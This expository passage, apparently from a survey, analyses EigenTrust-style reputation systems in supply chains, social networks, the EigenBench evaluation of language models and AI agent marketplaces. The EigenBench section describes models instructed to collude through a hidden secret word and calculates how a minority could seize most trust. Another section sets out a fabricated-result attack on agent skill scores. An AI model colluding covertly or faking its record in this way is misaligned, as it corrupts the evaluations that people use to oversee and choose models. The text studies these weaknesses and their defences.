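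*ReputationChain* (2026), a proposal for supply chains, credits EigenTrust and PeerTrust with helping to set the main directions for research on reputation systems. In its setting, companies must register before taking part. Registration makes fake identities more expensive but does not rule them out, because a company can hold several valid identities through its subsidiaries.

#### Social networks and cryptocurrency

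Karma3 Labs, the company that develops OpenRank, applied EigenTrust to Farcaster and Lens, two social networks whose records of who follows whom are open to outside developers. The company's *ts-eigencaster* software package for Farcaster counts a follow as a positive rating, and developers can also count mentions, replies and reposts. Its *Global Profile Ranking API* offers one ranking based only on follows and another based on likes, reposts, replies and mentions, with mentions counting most. None of these actions corresponds to reporting a bad download, so the scores measure attention more directly than honesty.

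By default, the software pre-trusts all profiles equally and uses a restart weight of 0.8. At this weight, 96% of trust comes directly from the restart or through a single rating, so a profile's score depends mostly on its direct followers. The default settings also make fake followers valuable. Suppose a network has 100,000 profiles, and 10,000 of them are fakes that follow only one account. The fakes receive 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of all trust from the restart and pass on a fifth of it. The account they follow gets 0.016 from them, which is 1,600 times the average score.

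Developers can instead pre-trust a list of profiles they choose, the first 20 profiles to join, or the profiles that a particular user follows. Karma3 Labs' *Ranking Strategies on Lens* starts from ten chosen profiles. If no chain of follows leads from these profiles to the 10,000 fakes, the fakes have no trust to pass on. Karma3 Labs states that pre-trusted peers greatly help detect fake profiles, but the package's documentation gives no measurements.

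High scores can be worth money. According to EigenCloud, a business partner of OpenRank, more than 500 airdrops (giveaways of cryptocurrency tokens) had used OpenRank by September 2025, distributing millions in rewards. OpenRank also powered Farcaster feeds and a weekly ranking of contributors on Cura, a social app that pays rewards. These payments give people a reason to buy followers or create fake ones. OpenRank's checks on the calculation do not verify that the follows behind the scores are genuine.

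Neynar, another company that serves Farcaster developers, competes with OpenRank. It describes its own user score as the main reputation tool in those developers' apps, some of which use the score to keep tokens away from fake accounts. In a smaller trial, Madhwal and Pouwelse built MeritRank into a music-sharing app as a proof of concept (*Web3Recommend*, 2023).

#### Language models that judge one another

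*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses EigenTrust to measure how well language models fit a set of values, such as kindness. Two models answer the same question, and a third judges which answer fits the values better or declares a tie. The judge is not told which models wrote the answers, and the answering models are not shown the criteria. The method uses many such comparisons to estimate how often each judge would pick each model's answer as the best. These estimates replace normalised local trust.

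The method gives more weight to the judgments of models that score well themselves, so it assumes that a kind model is a good judge of kindness, much as EigenTrust assumes that good providers rate honestly. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every trait. A plainspoken model, for example, may not be a better judge of plain speaking.

In a test of the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 15 models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. But the best-scoring model had only 1.6 times as much weight as the worst-scoring one, so a plain average of the judgments would probably have given a similar ranking.

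Seven people, including some of the researchers, also judged answers for kindness. The average distance between a person's scores and a model's was 0.313, and the reported distance between people was the same. But the published formula for the distance between people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without these zeros, the distance is 0.366, so people agreed with the models slightly more than with one another. Part of this gap may be noise, because each person judged only about 50 questions.

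EigenBench normally has no pre-trusted peers and no restart, which leaves it open to collusion. Chang and colleagues tested this by instructing some models to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. They added as many as five of these colluders to a group of three ordinary models. The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew, but the ordinary models kept roughly the same scores relative to one another. The colluders did not always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expected more obedient ones to dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

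A minority could be enough. Suppose two of ten models collude. The honest judges give them a fair 20% of their trust, while the colluders give only 5% of theirs to the other eight. The scores settle when equal amounts of trust flow in both directions:

0.05 W = 0.2 (1 − W)

The two colluders then hold W = 0.8, or 80% of all trust.

A restart would limit this. In a variant of EigenBench, human judges play a role similar to that of pre-trusted peers. In each round, a fixed share of trust goes to the models in proportion to the judges' scores. The judges receive no trust, so colluding models cannot take over their role by scoring well. Chang and colleagues tried this variant with two judges and six models, but the published experiment with colluders does not use it.

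#### Reputation among AI agents

AI agents that buy services from one another also need a way to choose providers. Ramji and colleagues cite a study of a registry where agents can leave voluntary ratings. It found fewer than 4,000 ratings in total, and manipulating a typical provider's score cost only $0.0027. A method like EigenTrust would have few ratings to work with there, and an attacker could cheaply add more.

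In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) avoid ratings by using tasks whose results a program can check. They cite EigenTrust as a standard example of giving each participant one global score, but they score each agent separately for each skill. They do not pass trust between agents, so they need no pre-trusted peers. In tests with 14 agents on tasks in simulated apps, separate scores gave a small benefit. Separate scores help most when agents specialise, their records are short, and agents good at one skill tend to be good at related ones.

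To make up for short records, the method borrows results from related skills at a reduced weight, β. An agent's estimated success rate is its average result, with each borrowed result counting as β of a result. This creates an opening for attackers. Suppose an agent has completed one easy task and has never tried the skill a buyer needs. With β = 0.1, its estimate is:

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1) = 1

The low weight cancels out, as it does in PeerTrust when all of a peer's raters have low credibility. The attacker would beat an honest agent that had succeeded in nine out of ten relevant tasks. In Xia and Wang's experiment, a single fabricated result on an easy skill was enough for the attack to work. The method had always chosen the best available agent before the attack, but afterward its choices fell short of the best by an average of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

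Lowering β does not prevent the attack, because any value above zero cancels out. Xia and Wang therefore do not count results from other skills for an agent with no record in the required skill. This makes the attack harder but does not stop it. An attacker that fails its only relevant task can still score above an honest agent with an estimate of 0.9, but with β = 0.1 it needs more than 90 successes at the easy skill.
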